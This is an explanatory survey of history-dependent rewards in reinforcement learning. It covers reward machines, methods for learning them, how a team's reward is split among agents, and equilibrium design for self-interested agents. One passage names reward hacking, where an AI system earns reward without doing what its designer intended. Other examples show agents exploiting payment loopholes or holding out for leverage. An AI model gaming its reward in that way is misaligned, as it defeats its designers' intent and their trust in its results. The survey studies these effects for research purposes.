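# History-dependent (non-Markovian) rewards for groups of AI agents and data contributors

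## What it means for a reward to depend on history

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward after each step, and shifts its behaviour toward whatever earns more. Economists study much the same arrangement, with people or firms as the agents and money as the reward. In the standard reinforcement learning model, the reward depends only on the agent's current situation and the act it chooses there. A history-dependent, or non-Markovian, reward also depends on earlier events. For example, a courier robot might earn a point for reaching the office only if it picked up the coffee first, and a survey contributor's fee this month might depend on how accurate last month's answers proved to be.

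The designer, whom many papers call the principal, sets the rewards. With one agent, the designer's main difficulty is writing a rule about the past compactly enough for a learning program to use. With several agents, the designer also faces a strategic problem, because each agent responds to the rule and to how the others respond.

### Decision processes and games

The usual model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by five items: the states S the world can be in and the actions A open to the agent, both finite in number, a reward function r, a transition function p and a number γ. The function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) gives the reward for that step. The process is called Markov because neither function takes the states and actions before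 s as an input, so an agent that takes action a in state s faces the same probabilities and rewards whatever it did before.

The last item, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each step of delay. An agent that discounts maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The main alternative is the mean payoff, the long-run average per step. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) covers both. The choice between them can decide what an agent does. At γ = 0.9, a single payment of 10 now is worth the same as a payment of 1 at every step forever, and at any lower γ the single payment is worth more. Under mean payoff the single payment is worth nothing, because it averages out to zero over time. The choice matters particularly for history-dependent schemes, because they often hold money back until a record is complete.

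With more than one agent, the model becomes a stochastic game. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) defines it by the number of agents n, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that depends on all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. It reduces to a Markov decision process when n = 1 and to a matrix game, the payoff table of game theory, when there is only one state. When there are several agents, each one's reward depends on what the others do, even if no reward function depends on the past.

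"Maximise your reward" is not a complete instruction in such a game, so theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) describes one way to find such a set. The method treats each state as a payoff table and solves the tables one by one. Each entry is the total reward an agent can expect if everyone plays those actions now and follows the equilibrium afterwards. A scheme is incentive compatible when doing as asked, or reporting truthfully, is each agent's best choice under the stated assumptions. These assumptions matter because a scheme can be incentive compatible for patient agents but not for impatient ones.

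### Writing the past into the payment rule

The formal study of history-dependent rewards goes back to *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), in which Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove considered a robot that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if someone had recently asked for it. The state "coffee delivered" is not enough to determine the reward, so they let the reward function take a whole history ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ as input.

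Nobody can list such a function's value for every history, because there are infinitely many histories. Bacchus and colleagues instead attached rewards to formulas in a logic of the past, with operators such as "previously", "once" and "since". For example, three formulas are enough to reward prompt delivery. The first gives r₁ if the request came exactly one step ago, the second gives r₂ if it came within two steps, and the third gives r₃ if it came within three. A delivery after one step earns all three rewards, while one after three steps earns only r₃. Their algorithm then labelled each state of the world with a formula that recorded only as much of the past as the rewards required.

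Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea the form that most later work uses. A reward machine is a finite-state automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states that reads events one at a time and outputs rewards. In its simple version it has four parts:

- a finite set U of machine states;
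- an initial state u₀ in U;
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state after the machine reads the set of events σ in state u;
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the payment for that step.

A labelling function L(s, a, s′) lists the events in each step, and the machine takes this list as input. The general version of the machine outputs a reward function at each step instead of a number, and some versions add terminal states that end the task. A machine with a single state can represent any ordinary Markovian reward, because such a reward doesn't depend on earlier steps.

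Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, use a small mining world as their example. An agent walks around a grid that contains equipment, gold, platinum, a market and some traps. It must pick up equipment, then find ore, then carry the ore to the market. Reaching the market pays 1 after gold and 1.1 after platinum, and stepping into a trap ends the episode with nothing. The machine needs five states: start, equipped, carrying gold, carrying platinum, and finished. One run goes like this:

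| Step | Event | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | start | 0 |
| 2 | equipment | equipped | 0 |
| 3 | none | equipped | 0 |
| 4 | platinum | carrying platinum | 0 |
| 5 | none | carrying platinum | 0 |
| 6 | none | carrying platinum | 0 |
| 7 | market | finished | 1.1 |

(Corazza and colleagues mistakenly end the reward sequence for this run in 1, which contradicts their own rule.) If an agent walks over the platinum before it has any equipment, the machine stays at "start", and going to the market from that state earns a reward of 0.

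### Making the reward Markovian again

Stepping onto the market square can thus give a reward of 0, 1 or 1.1, depending on the machine's state. The product construction therefore takes the pair (s, u), world state and machine state, as the state of a new decision process. Action a leads from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with probability p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and with probability zero otherwise. The reward for the step is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)), which depends only on the current step.

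Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected discounted reward in the new process as in the old one, and Rens and Raskin show that this also holds for mean payoff. An agent in an ordinary Markov decision process can ignore the past without losing reward, so an agent in the new process can base its decisions on the current pair alone. It needs no memory beyond the machine's state, and every standard learning algorithm applies unchanged.

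The construction also shows that a reward is history-dependent only relative to a particular description of the world. If the mining world's state had included the contents of the agent's bag, the same rewards would have been Markovian from the start.

An agent can learn faster if it is given the reward machine as well as the rewards. Suppose a courier robot reaches the office before it has found any coffee. An ordinary learner learns only that going to the office without coffee earns nothing. Toro Icarte and colleagues have the learner replay the same step as if the machine had been in each of its other states, so it also learns how to reach the office when it is carrying coffee.

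### The price, and the limit

The first drawback of adding a reward machine is a larger state space. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), the coffee task takes place on a 12 × 9 grid, or 108 positions, and its machine has four states. That makes up to 432 pairs of position and machine state, which is few enough to be harmless. But *Decentralized Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Reward Machines* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives each of n agents its own machine, so the joint state space becomes S × U₁ × … × Uₙ, where S already combines the positions of all the agents. With this setup, two agents in the coffee task would have 186,624 joint states and three would have about 80 million. Hu and colleagues avoid working with the full joint space by letting each agent act on its own state and machine state,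 and by estimating the value of its actions from nearby agents only. They prove that the influence of other agents on that value shrinks exponentially with distance. The method sacrifices some precision, since it only comes close to a stationary point, which need not be the best joint policy.

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) note in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* that translating logical formulas into reward machines typically produces large automata that obscure the original task. They use the logic only to detect events, and a small reward machine to track the stages of the task.

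A second difficulty is that the agent must know the machine's state or work it out. If the agent sees every event that the machine reads, it can run a copy of the machine and always know the state. If its sensors are unreliable, it can only assign probabilities to the possible states. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the agent steps onto the coffee machine's square and a noisy sensor reports coffee. By Bayes' rule, the agent then puts probability 0.65 on "has coffee" and 0.35 on "still at the start", and must choose its next move using those probabilities. An incentive that depends on a record therefore works only as well as the agents can tell where they stand in it.

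A finite reward machine can only sort histories into finitely many classes, each describable by a regular expression (a pattern built from sequence, choice and repetition), and more computing power does not remove this limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting as the standard example of what such a machine cannot do. No reward machine can reward an agent in proportion to the number of times it has ever visited a square, because that number has no upper bound and the machine would need a new state for each value. Capping the count makes this possible but can require many states, since counting up to ten takes eleven. The limit can still matter when many agents respond strategically. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)* (2024) notes that the best achievable outcome of a game may be beyond what any finite machine can produce.

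### Learning the machine from data

So far, the designer has written the machine by hand. Often no one has written one, and the learner must infer the rule from only the steps and rewards it observes.

Rens and Raskin learn the machine by adapting L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning automata, which alternates between two kinds of query. In the first, the agent asks what rewards a given sequence of events produces, and finds out by acting the sequence out. In the second, it asks whether its current guess at the machine is right, which in practice means testing the guess until a counterexample turns up. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the machine. However, the agent must be able to reset the world and begin again, which is easy in a simulator but not in a market.

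Most methods also need someone to supply the list of relevant events. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, remove that requirement. They search the data for reward conflicts, which are pairs of occasions on which the same action took the agent from the same state to the same next state but earned different rewards. Each conflict is a sign that the reward depended on something earlier. Their program assigns every recorded step to a machine state so that no conflicts remain, starting with two machine states and adding another whenever no assignment works. More recently, *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) also does without a labelling function, and *RM-VLM* (2026) builds machines from task descriptions in ordinary language.

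Noisy rewards make learning harder. If market prices fluctuate, the same history may earn 0.95 one day and 1 the next, and a learner that requires an exact fit finds either no machine or an enormous one that fits the noise. Corazza and colleagues, who published a shorter version of their work in 2022, assume that the learner knows a bound on the noise. They count a machine as consistent if every observed reward lies within that bound of the average reward the machine assigns at that step. When a new episode contradicts the current machine, their algorithm first tries to adjust the machine's rewards. If that fails, it looks for the smallest new structure that fits. They prove that the method converges to a machine with the correct average rewards, and hence to an optimal policy, provided that no reward's range of noisy values contains the range of another reward with a different average. A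 reward spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 beside one spread between 0 and 1 breaks this condition. In their noisy mining world, an earlier algorithm built for exact rewards kept inferring larger machines until it ran out of time. Without noise, the two algorithms did equally well.

A reward machine's transitions between states can also be random. Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, imagine an office coffee machine that brews weak coffee 10% of the time. The office refuses weak coffee and pays nothing for it. The payment depends on an unseen event at the moment of brewing, so averaging the payments is not enough to model it. Their method lets the reward machine change states at random and uses a statistical test to decide whether two histories really lead to different rewards.

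Events may also be noisy even when payments are not. In Parac and colleagues' method, the agent learns a machine while it learns to act, and looks for a new one when its beliefs at the end of episodes differ too much, on average, from how the episodes ended. Across grid worlds and a continuous world of moving balls, agents trained this way did about as well as agents given a correct handwritten machine, and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network for memory. The method assumes that the agent can tell without error when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, a signal that a designer lacks when paying for work that is hard to verify.

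### Where the memory sits

Noise and several other arrangements that are easy to confuse with history-dependence can also produce reward conflicts, so a conflict does not prove that the payment rule depends on past events.

People most often confuse history dependence with delay. In chess, the reward comes only at the end of the game, but it is still Markovian because the final position determines who won. A history-dependent reward can also be immediate. One of the formulas in Bacchus and colleagues rewards the agent as soon as it first reaches a goal and never again. The mining reward is both delayed and history-dependent, which is typical of the examples in this literature and probably part of why people confuse the two.

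A reward can also change over time without depending on history, as when a designer raises all prices every January. The same act then earns different amounts on different dates, but two agents who take it in the same state on the same date earn the same amount, whatever they did before. Such changes alone therefore give nobody a reason to build up a good record. If the date is added to the state, the reward depends only on the state and the act.

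Under partial observation, a reward that depends only on the present state can look exactly like one that depends on history, because the agent sees only part of that state. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) studies learned machines for agents in this position. The agent lacks a fact about the world rather than an entry in the payer's record of past events. An agent that saw every relevant event can reconstruct that record, but a fact about the world may have left no trace the agent could have seen. History can also affect transitions, and *DeepDFA* (2026) separates processes in which the past enters through the reward function, the transitions, or both.

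For groups, the most consequential confusion is between rewards that depend on history and strategies that do. Suppose two agents decide every day whether to share data or withhold it, and the rewards for each combination of choices never change. If both share, each gets 3. If both withhold, each gets 1. If only one withholds, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now suppose each agent shares until the other withholds, then withholds forever. With discount factor γ, sharing every day is worth 3/(1 − γ), while withholding from today on is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Sharing is at least as good when γ ≥ 1/2, so the two strategies then form a Nash equilibrium. An agent's past conduct affects its future rewards here because the other agent's strategy depends on history, while the reward rule uses only the current day's choices.

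A designer could put a single agent in the same position without a second player by using a reward machine with two states. In the first state, the machine gives a reward of 3 for sharing and 5 for withholding, and it moves to the second state as soon as the agent withholds. It then stays there permanently, giving 1 for withholding and 0 for sharing. The agent faces the same decision problem with or without a second player, and no amount of data on its own rewards would distinguish the two cases.

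Whether history dependence comes from the payment rule or from the players' strategies matters when somebody wants to change the outcome. A reward machine pays what its designer programmed it to pay, but a player who has threatened to punish can reconsider and switch strategies. Economists therefore distinguish a payment scheme from the behaviour under it. A static scheme always pays or taxes the same act in the same state equally, while a dynamic scheme may vary the amount with history. Agents with memories can play history-dependent strategies under either. A designer who adds memory to the payment rule, for example with a reward machine meant to change which equilibria a game has, therefore adds to whatever memory the players already have.

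## Dividing a team's history-dependent reward among its members

Agents that share one goal have no reason to threaten or punish each other, so their reward needs memory only to describe the task. The remaining difficulty is that each agent can learn very little from a reward that arrives only once, after a long series of steps by several agents.

*Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way of splitting the reward that much later work builds on. In its main example, three agents on a 10 × 10 grid must get agent 1 to a goal square. A red region blocks agent 1, a yellow region blocks agent 2 and a green region blocks agent 3. Each region opens when the button of its colour is pressed. One agent can press the yellow or the green button, but two agents must stand on the red button together. So agent 1 presses yellow, agent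 2 crosses the yellow region and presses green, agent 3 crosses the green region and joins agent 2 on the red button, and agent 1 crosses the red region to the goal. A team reward machine tracks these stages and gives a reward of 1 when agent 1 arrives.

### Why the team's machine is hard to learn from

The simplest approach treats the team as one large agent. Three agents with five moves each have 125 joint actions in each of a million joint positions, and the learner needs a separate value for every combination at every stage of the task. Neary and colleagues estimate the total at about two billion values, so they ran this centralised learner with only two agents. The learner must also communicate with every agent at every step.

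Separate policies avoid that explosion, but agents that all learn from the same team reward get credit for each other's work. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three repair robots. Two of them must meet at headquarters, and then the team must visit a red station and a yellow station. If robots 1 and 2 meet and robot 2 then visits both stations, all three robots receive the full reward even if robot 3 never moves, so training reinforces robot 3's idleness. Robot 3 saves nothing by standing still, so this isn't free riding in the strategic sense.

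Each agent also sees only some of the events that the team machine reads, so it can't always work out the machine's state.

### Projecting the machine onto each agent's events

Neary and colleagues give each agent a smaller machine of its own, derived from the team's:

1. The designer lists the events that each agent can observe or will hear about. Agent 1's list has the yellow press, the red press and the arrival at the goal. Agent 2's has all three button presses and its own steps on and off the red button. Agent 3's has the green press, the red press and its own steps on and off the red button. Every event must be on at least one list.
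2. For each agent, the designer merges any two states of the team machine that an unlisted event connects, because the agent can't tell them apart. If a merged state then leads to two different states on the same event, those two merge as well.
3. A merged state counts as finished if it contains a finished state of the team machine. The agent's local machine pays 1 on entering it.
4. The designer runs the local machines in parallel and compares the result with the team machine. In the parallel version, an event moves every local machine that lists it, and it can happen only if all of those machines are ready for it. The task is finished when every local machine has finished.

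For agent 1, the five team states between the yellow press and the red press merge into one, so its task is to press the yellow button, wait for the red button to be pressed, and go to the goal. Agent 2's machine ends sooner because agent 1's arrival at the goal is not on agent 2's list. The states before and after that arrival merge, so agent 2 earns its reward as soon as the red button is pressed.

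The comparison in the last step tests for bisimilarity. Two machines are bisimilar if their states can be paired, starting with the two initial states, so that paired states agree on whether the task is finished and allow the same events. Each event must also lead from one pair to another. Some tasks fail this test, as *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2009) showed for automata in general. That paper also gave exact conditions for passing the test with two agents, and *Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata* (2011) studied larger groups.

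If the machines are bisimilar, then for any sequence of events, the team machine outputs a reward of 1 exactly when every local machine outputs 1 for the events in the sequence that are on its agent's list. So if every agent completes its own part, the team completes its task. If the machines are not bisimilar, the designer can add events to the lists and test again.

The guarantee also needs conditions on the events. If the designer leaves the yellow press off agent 1's list, agent 1's machine gives it no reason to press the button, and agent 2 waits at the yellow region forever. The bisimilarity test doesn't detect this mistake, because agent 2's machine still puts the yellow press first, so the order of events is correct. Neary and colleagues therefore also require that each event be on the list of at least one agent that controls it. When several agents list the same event, they must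 confirm it with each other before any of their machines changes state.

Under these conditions, each agent can train alone. Whenever an agent reaches a point where a shared event could occur, the program simulates its teammates' confirmation with a fixed probability (0.3 in the experiments). In the 2020 tests, ten agents trained this way learned to meet at one place and then go to separate goals, while two other methods did not produce a working policy in the allotted time.

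### What individual success rates imply for the team

Let Vᵢ be the probability that agent i completes its part, and V the probability that the team completes the task. Neary and colleagues prove that

max{0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)} ≤ V ≤ min{V₁, …, V_N}.

For three agents with a success rate of 0.95 each, the lower bound is 2.85 − 2 = 0.85 and the upper bound is 0.95. The team reaches the upper bound when the agents always fail together and the lower bound when no two ever fail at the same time. Independent failures would give 0.95³ ≈ 0.857, close to the lower bound. The lower bound falls by 0.05 with each added agent at the same success rate, so it is 0.5 for ten agents and 0 for twenty.

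In these bounds, each Vᵢ is the agent's success rate while the whole team is acting. Its success rate in solo training can't be substituted, because it may be higher when the simulated teammates always confirm eventually. The theorem also assumes undiscounted rewards, because discounting would make an agent's expected reward differ from its probability of success. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.9, so the values the agents learned can't be used directly in the formula.

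### When an agent cannot see what it depends on

*Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria et al., 2025) uses the example of a flooded building to show how projection can fail. Agent 1 must close a leaking pipe (P) and unlock a door (D). Agent 2 must start a generator (G) after the door is unlocked. If the generator starts before the pipe is closed, the task can no longer be completed. Agent 1 observes P and D, and agent 2 observes D and G.

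| Order of events | Agent 1 observes | Agent 2 observes | Local rewards | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, D, G | P, D | D, G | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| D, P, G | D, P | D, G | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| D, G, P | D, P | D, G | 1 and 1 | 0 |

Agent 2 observes the same thing in all three cases, so it can't learn to wait for the pipe. In the last case, both agents earn their full local reward even though the team fails the task, and the bisimilarity test rejects the division.

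Adding P to agent 2's list would solve the problem, but agent 2 would then observe every event, so its local machine would be the whole team machine. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (2024) explains that, more generally, when agents depend heavily on each other, each local machine can grow nearly as large as the team's, so projection has little benefit.

Corazza and colleagues use knowledge of the building instead. A one-way ramp separates the pipe from the door, so agent 1 can't return to the pipe after unlocking the door. This means P never follows D, and only the first row of the table can occur. In their method, an expert writes such facts as a diagram of temporal-logic formulas, which a program converts into an automaton C. The designer runs C alongside the team machine and, separately, alongside the combined local machines, then tests whether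 the two results are bisimilar. C removes the sequences that the diagram rules out, so differences between the machines on those sequences don't affect the test. If the test succeeds, the original guarantee and the same bounds on team success hold for every sequence that can occur. Any division that passes the strict test also passes this one.

The guarantee depends on the diagram being accurate. If agent 1 could climb back up the ramp, the last row of the table would be possible again and the guarantee would no longer hold.

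The same kind of knowledge also shortens training. If agent 1 unlocks the door while the pipe is still leaking, it can no longer earn a reward, so the program ends the episode.

On the generator task, the decentralised agents converged in about a tenth as many steps as a centralised learner, over 50 runs. They also learned faster than a centralised learner on a laboratory task, where one agent could detect only fire, the other could detect only radiation, and both had to go to the right tool for the accident. On a version of the three-button task, the centralised learner had not converged after a million steps, though Corazza and colleagues ran it only twice, compared with ten runs for the other methods. Because the tenfold gain is relative to a centralised learner, it includes the benefit of splitting the task, which the relaxed test made possible here. Causal knowledge also helped the centralised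 learner on the generator task.

### Divisions that are valid but do not work

A division can pass the bisimilarity test and still fail in practice, because the test compares orders of events and doesn't account for agents getting in each other's way. Neary and colleagues assume that no agent's movements affect another's. In Shah and colleagues' repair example, the yellow and red stations both lie in or beyond a hazardous region that only one robot can occupy at a time. A robot that has finished its part at the yellow station has no reason to leave, and may keep a teammate from ever reaching the red station.

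Shah and colleagues therefore show every agent the state of the overall task and add a small team reward to its individual one. Without information about the overall task, the robots mostly failed at the repairs. To divide the task, the program starts with ten valid divisions and tries them all during training, gradually favouring those under which the agents have recently done well. This method beat both an undivided team machine and a division fixed in advance in all five test environments.

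In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025) give each agent its own task and reward the team with 1 only when all the tasks are complete. To give agents earlier feedback, they add γΦ′ − Φ to each agent's reward at every step, where Φ and Φ′ are 1 if the agent's own task is complete before and after the step, respectively, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent that finishes its task gets a bonus of 0.9 and then loses 0.1 at every later step. If the episode never ends, those losses total exactly 0.9 when discounted to the moment of finishing, which cancels the bonus. The bonus therefore speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best, although an agent keeps part of it if the episode stops early.

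None of their teams learned well without this addition. With it and a pretrained encoding of the tasks, pairs of agents succeeded about 82% of the time in a world of buttons and doors, and teams of four about 74%. The pairs' success fell to 52% on tasks whose automata had up to ten states, twice the maximum in training. The method requires every agent to see the whole environment, so it doesn't help with cases like the hidden pipe.

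*SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) avoids building a machine for the whole team, because such a machine can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Instead, a central planner samples sequences of subtasks until it finds a compatible set, then assigns them to the agents, which carry them out with their own policies. The planner can handle requirements such as "at least two robots at once" or "inspect the area before anyone enters", and the agents can take on new combinations of subtasks without retraining.

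### Learning from neighbours

The graph-based method of Hu and colleagues gives each agent its own reward machine from the start, so there is no team machine to divide. The team's reward is the average of the individual rewards. If an agent ignores others more than κ links away in a network when learning, its estimated value changes by at most R̄γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ), where R̄ is the largest possible reward per step.

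For small neighbourhoods, that bound can be very loose. At γ = 0.9 and κ = 1, it is 8.1R̄, while the value itself can't exceed 10R̄. The bound doesn't fall below R̄ until κ reaches 21. The evidence for using small neighbourhoods therefore comes mainly from experiments.

In a 2021 simulation of COVID-19 in Italy's 20 regions, each region's reward machine discouraged two consecutive weeks of overfull hospitals or of lockdown. Learning with direct neighbours (κ = 1) raised the total reward by 218% over learning alone, and including regions two links away added another 4%. The gain came partly from extra information and partly from training each agent to raise the rewards of the neighbours it learns from. With six delivery drones, however, learning alone worked best, possibly because larger neighbourhoods gave the agents too many combinations to learn.

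Agents with separate machines can also share what they learn about the world. In *Towards Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, Trapasso, Bavaro and colleagues train delivery agents one after another and pass on each one's estimates of how the environment responds to actions. In preliminary tests, the later agents learned faster and found quicker routes.

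### The assumption of a shared goal

In all these methods, the designer chooses the rewards that train the agents, and the agents have no interests apart from those rewards. The local machines in the button task each give a reward of 1, but these rewards are only training signals, and nobody has to divide real money.

If the three agents were separate firms splitting a fee, agent 1 could refuse to press the yellow button until the others promised it a larger share, since none of them can earn anything unless it presses the button. An agent could also withhold its confirmation of a shared event. In a network like Hu and colleagues', an agent that kept only its own reward would have no reason to consider its neighbours' rewards. The bounds on team success don't cover these cases because they assume that every agent carries out its trained policy and confirms shared events when they happen.

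## What memory lets a designer achieve among self-interested agents

A designer can only add incentives, usually money, to those that self-interested agents already have. In computer science, equilibrium design is the study of what these added incentives can achieve.

### Changing a game that already exists

In equilibrium design, the designer is given a game in which each agent's possible moves and payoffs are already set. The designer can only add payments or taxes, and then asks which Nash equilibria the altered game has. Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, mention London's Ultra Low Emission Zone as a real example. The city does not decide where people drive and may be unable to enforce a ban, but it can charge drivers for entering the zone.

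The older field of mechanism design builds the game. An auctioneer, for example, decides who may bid, who wins and who pays. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this as the inverse of ordinary game theory, because it starts with the desired behaviour and works out the game. The paper also treats reward hacking, where an AI system earns reward without doing what its designer intended, as the counterpart of a failure of incentive compatibility. Mechanism designers usually require incentive compatibility, whereas an equilibrium designer cares only about the outcome and its cost.

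An outside party can sometimes influence agents' choices without paying anything. In an example from *K-Implementation* (2011), two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 from the fast provider or 4 from the slow one, and half as much if both pick the same provider. An outside party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and promises agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 then does better with the fast provider whether agent 2 chooses fast (13 against 4) or slow (6 against 2). Agent 2 does better with the slow provider whether agent 1 chooses fast (4 against 3) or slow (12 against 6). They therefore choose different providers, and the outside party pays nothing. This requires only that the agents believe the promises.

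That game lasts only one round, so a designer with enough freedom doesn't need memory. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026) considers a designer who can rewrite a whole payoff table, but only with values from a fixed list. Two different values are enough to make a chosen action strictly best for every player, whatever the others do. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the designer needs three values to make the chosen outcome the only equilibrium.

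*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) uses machine learning to design incentives for one-round games with any number of players. It relies on correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal. A shared history of play can serve as that signal, so past play can affect what the players do even if the payments don't depend on it.

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2019) posed the problem for games that go on forever in *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*. Their designer has a fixed budget to divide among pairs of agents and states. The scheme is static, and an agent receives the same subsidy each time the game visits the paired state. The designer states its goal as a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the robots never stop making deliveries". The weak version of the problem is to decide whether some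 subsidy scheme makes the formula true in at least one Nash equilibrium. The strong version is to decide whether, under some scheme, an equilibrium exists and the formula is true in every equilibrium.

Static subsidies can achieve a good deal. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024), the longer version of that work, describes two robots that shuttle between opposite corners of a 3 × 2 grid. Each move lowers a robot's payoff by 1, and each arrival at the next corner raises it by 3. The shortest trip takes two moves through either of two middle squares, so a robot averages 1/2 per move on both routes and has no reason to prefer either. If both robots keep using the same middle square at the same time, they may collide.

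The designer offers one robot an extra reward of 1 per trip through the first middle square, and the other robot an extra 1 per trip through the second. Each robot now averages 1 per move on its subsidised route and less on any other. So in every equilibrium the robots keep apart in the long run, and the designer needs to see only the current move.

### Paying only for the right route

Najib and Perelli replace the static subsidy with a reward machine that outputs a payment for every agent at each step. Each payment is a non-negative whole number, and the payments in any one step can't total more than a budget β. All payoffs are mean payoffs, meaning long-run averages over the steps. If the machine pays agent i τᵢ in a step, the agent's payoff for that step rises by τᵢ. The designer's payoff falls by the sum of all the payments, so a scheme that pays too much for good behaviour counts as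 a failure.

A game can have many equilibria, so Najib and Perelli define two kinds of success. A machine achieves weak improvement by Δ if it raises the designer's payoff in the best equilibrium by more than Δ, and strong improvement by Δ if it does so in the worst equilibrium. Weak improvement suits a designer who expects agents to settle on the best equilibrium, and strong improvement suits one who can't assume that.

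Their example has a single robot and four locations. The robot starts at t and can reach m only through l or r, and from m it returns to t. It cannot stay in the same place for two steps in a row. The designer gets 2 each time the robot visits m, which counts as a delivery, and 1 each time it visits l. Visits to t and r are worth nothing to the designer, who wants the robot to avoid r because it is under maintenance. The robot gets no reward of its own at any location.

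Without payments the robot is indifferent, so any behavior is an equilibrium. In the best equilibrium for the designer, the robot cycles through t, l and m, which gives the designer (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1 per step. In the worst, it alternates between t and r, which gives 0. Weak improvement is impossible here because the best case can't get any better, so payments can only help by ruling out bad equilibria.

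The designer has several options when β = 1. The table assumes the robot can step back from l to t, as it can from r.

| The designer pays 1 for | Robot's route in the worst equilibrium | Designer's mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | t, r | 0 |
| every visit to l | t, l | 0 |
| every visit to m | t, r, m | 1/3 |
| every visit to m through l | t, l, m | 2/3 |
| every second visit to m through l | t, l, m | 5/6 |

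The second and third schemes are static, and each leaves a loophole. If the payment is for l, the robot earns most by shuttling between t and l without delivering anything. If the payment is for m, the robot earns the same through either corridor and may choose the closed one. A payment of 1 at both l and m brings the robot through l to m, but it costs the designer 2 per round and again leaves 1/3. The reward machine in the fourth scheme records which corridor the robot used, so it can pay once for the whole route.

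In the last scheme, the machine also counts deliveries. The robot still has no better way to earn money, so it follows the same route for half the pay. More generally, suppose the machine pays 1 after every k deliveries. These take 3k steps and bring the designer 3k − 1, so the mean payoff is

(3k − 1)/(3k) = 1 − 1/(3k).

This rises with k but never reaches 1. A machine that pays after k + 1 deliveries does better than one that pays after k, but needs more states to count them. No finite machine can guarantee exactly 1, because the designer would have to pay nothing on average. A robot that earns nothing on average is indifferent again, and may go back to idling between t and r. Najib and Perelli therefore look for machines that come within any chosen distance ε of the target.

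*On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) found a similar gap for a designer who pays one agent to reach a target at the lowest expected cost. It assumes that an indifferent agent does whatever suits the designer least. The designer must therefore pay more than the break-even amount, but there is no smallest amount above it.

Najib and Perelli conclude that reward machines are strictly more effective than static subsidies, but their example depends heavily on the rule that payments be whole numbers. If the designer could pay 0.01 at l and 0.01 at m, the robot would average about 0.0067 per step on the proper route, 0.005 by shuttling between t and l, and 0.0033 by delivering through r. The robot would therefore take the proper route, and the designer would keep about 0.993 per step without using any memory. In this example, counting deliveries mostly compensates for not being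 able to make fractional payments.

### When deliveries cost the robot something

The robot accepts ever rarer payments only because delivering costs it nothing. In a variation not taken from Najib and Perelli, suppose each delivery costs the robot 0.2 and idling costs nothing. With one payment of 1 every k deliveries, a robot that cares about its mean payoff compares 1 − 0.2k with 0, so it is willing to deliver for any k up to 5. At k = 5 it only breaks even, so idling is also an equilibrium, and a designer who needs a guarantee can use at most k = 4. That gives the designer 11/12, or about 0.917.

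A robot that discounts the future is harder to satisfy, because it bears the costs first and receives the payment last. Let its discount factor be 0.9 per delivery. Valued at the time of the first delivery, a round of four is worth

0.9³ − 0.2(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³) ≈ 0.729 − 0.688 = 0.041,

so the robot accepts it. A round of five is worth about 0.656 − 0.819 = −0.163, so the robot refuses. With a discount factor of 0.8 it would accept no more than three.

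For the mean-payoff robot, there is still no best finite machine. Two payments in every nine deliveries leave the robot slightly better off than idling and give the designer 25/27, or about 0.926. Longer patterns come closer to 14/15, the designer's payoff when the robot exactly breaks even. With the discounting robot, the designer can delay payment for only a limited time, however many states the machine has.

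### Searching for the machine

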